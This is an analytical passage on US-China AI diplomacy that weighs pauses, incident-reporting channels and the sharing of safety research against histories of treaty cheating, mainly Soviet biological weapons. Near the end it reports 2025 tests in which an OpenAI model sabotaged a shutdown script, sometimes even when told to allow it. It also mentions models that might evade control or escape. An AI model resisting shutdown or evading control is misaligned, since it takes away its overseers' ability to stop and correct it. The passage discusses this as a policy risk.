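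By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its 2015 agreement on espionage. The US Trade Representative did so that spring, Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency agreed, but said that the number of attacks had fallen dramatically, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* The next month, the Department of Justice charged two Chinese men with hacking in association with China's Ministry of State Security from about 2006 to 2018; if the charges are right, the agreement did not stop this group.

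Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have intended to stop hacking, and used the agreement to win credit for a shift it was already making from easily detected military hackers to more skilled ones in the security ministry. Or it may have held back while relations with Washington made that worthwhile, and resumed when the Trump administration imposed tariffs and investment restrictions. The 2018 charges fit the first explanation better. But Chinese attacks on American networks fell in 2015 while those elsewhere increased, particularly in Southeast Asia, which suggests that diplomacy with Washington mattered.

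Christopher Porter of FireEye told Geller that the agreement "definitely worked" but set a "narrow norm" that Beijing found ways around. He may be giving the agreement too much credit, given when the decline began. Still, the United States gave up little by promising not to do something it said it did not do. It would have to give up far more under a limit on training AI, which would also be much harder to check.

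### Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better example for the skeptics. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly expanded its own program, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons.

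The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors presented this explanation in the United States in 1988 and helped persuade Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban, that it was plausible. Four years later he led an investigation in the city, which disproved the explanation by tracing the deaths to a plume from the laboratory.

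Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons program was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1992. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found no program. That suspicion had given Soviet scientists an excuse to continue their work.

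Defenders of the Biological Weapons Convention argue that a ban can be useful even when one party violates it. Almost no country now admits to having biological weapons, and scientists who work on them have to hide it, which makes recruiting and testing harder. These benefits are real, but they would have done little to help the target of a Soviet attack.

The United States lost less from Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention than the scale of the cheating suggests. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because he thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so the treaty only banned something he no longer wanted. A pause in AI would be different, because both governments want more capable models. If China cheated on a pause as thoroughly as the Soviet Union cheated on the convention, the United States could lose its lead before it found out.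 This is a strong argument against limits that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against a channel for reporting incidents, since Washington could ignore a report it did not believe.

### Does sharing safety work help a rival?

Safety research sometimes also makes AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI on people's judgments of which behavior was better, so that systems would do what people intended. OpenAI later used the approach to help turn a language model into ChatGPT, a hugely successful product. Military uses raise a similar problem. A general who doubts that his drones can tell a tank from a bus may keep them on the ground, but he could become willing to use them if safety advice made them more reliable.

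Dodge and Hochberg point to Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for civilian use. Some of the technology and trained people from that period ended up in weapons programs. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. But a reactor is itself a capability, so supplying one is more like giving China an advanced model than explaining how to test a model.

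Other safety knowledge gives a rival little extra power. When the United States described locks for nuclear weapons to the Soviets, it did not help them make a bomb more destructive. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association to share experience of accidents and safe operation. Safer reactors also run more reliably, so Soviet industry gained something. Western countries had good reason to accept that gain, because fallout from Chernobyl had reached them.

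The Carnegie Endowment suggests sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. It notes that technical research on frontier model safety has a longer history in the United States than in China, so American researchers would probably share more than they learned at first. Critics could reasonably call that a gift, but Americans would benefit if the shared knowledge kept a Chinese model from escaping. The case for sharing a method is weakest when the method makes every model more useful, as training on human judgments did, and strongest when it only reveals a fault. A test for pathogen design falls in between, because someone could learn from the questions what to try.

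### When each side would be right

Whether engagement is prudent depends partly on how far ahead the United States can stay. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of key inputs such as chipmaking tools will lose half its effectiveness in five to ten years. If that control keeps China several years behind, American developers could use the time to make their own models safe, and a shared pause would mostly help China. Xiao took Silicon Valley's shock at Moonshot's Kimi K3 model as a sign that China is only months behind. If so, denying it chips cannot prevent a dangerous Chinese accident for long, and Washington would need a contact in Beijing.

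The answer also depends on where the greatest danger lies. If it is Chinese power, staying ahead is worth some additional risk of accidents, but if it is AI that no government can control, speeding up increases the danger. Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence supports the second worry. They cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still got around it in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but their plan to develop AI as fast as possible would leave less time to fix this behavior.

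Talking would be naive if American officials relaxed their defenses because of a reassuring message, or kept postponing restrictions they thought necessary to save the next meeting. It would be a waste of time if Chinese officials did not answer during an incident. Sharing methods would be a mistake if Chinese developers used them mainly to improve their models while hiding their own test results. But refusing to talk would be a worse mistake if an American AI agent damaged a Chinese power station and nobody in Washington could explain it to Beijing in time.

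A mutual pause would be prudent if each country could detect the other's secret training runs before they produced a decisive lead, but nobody can do that yet. The senators who want a pause and the critics who expect China to cheat could both support research on detection, which would make a pause safer and cheating easier to prove.
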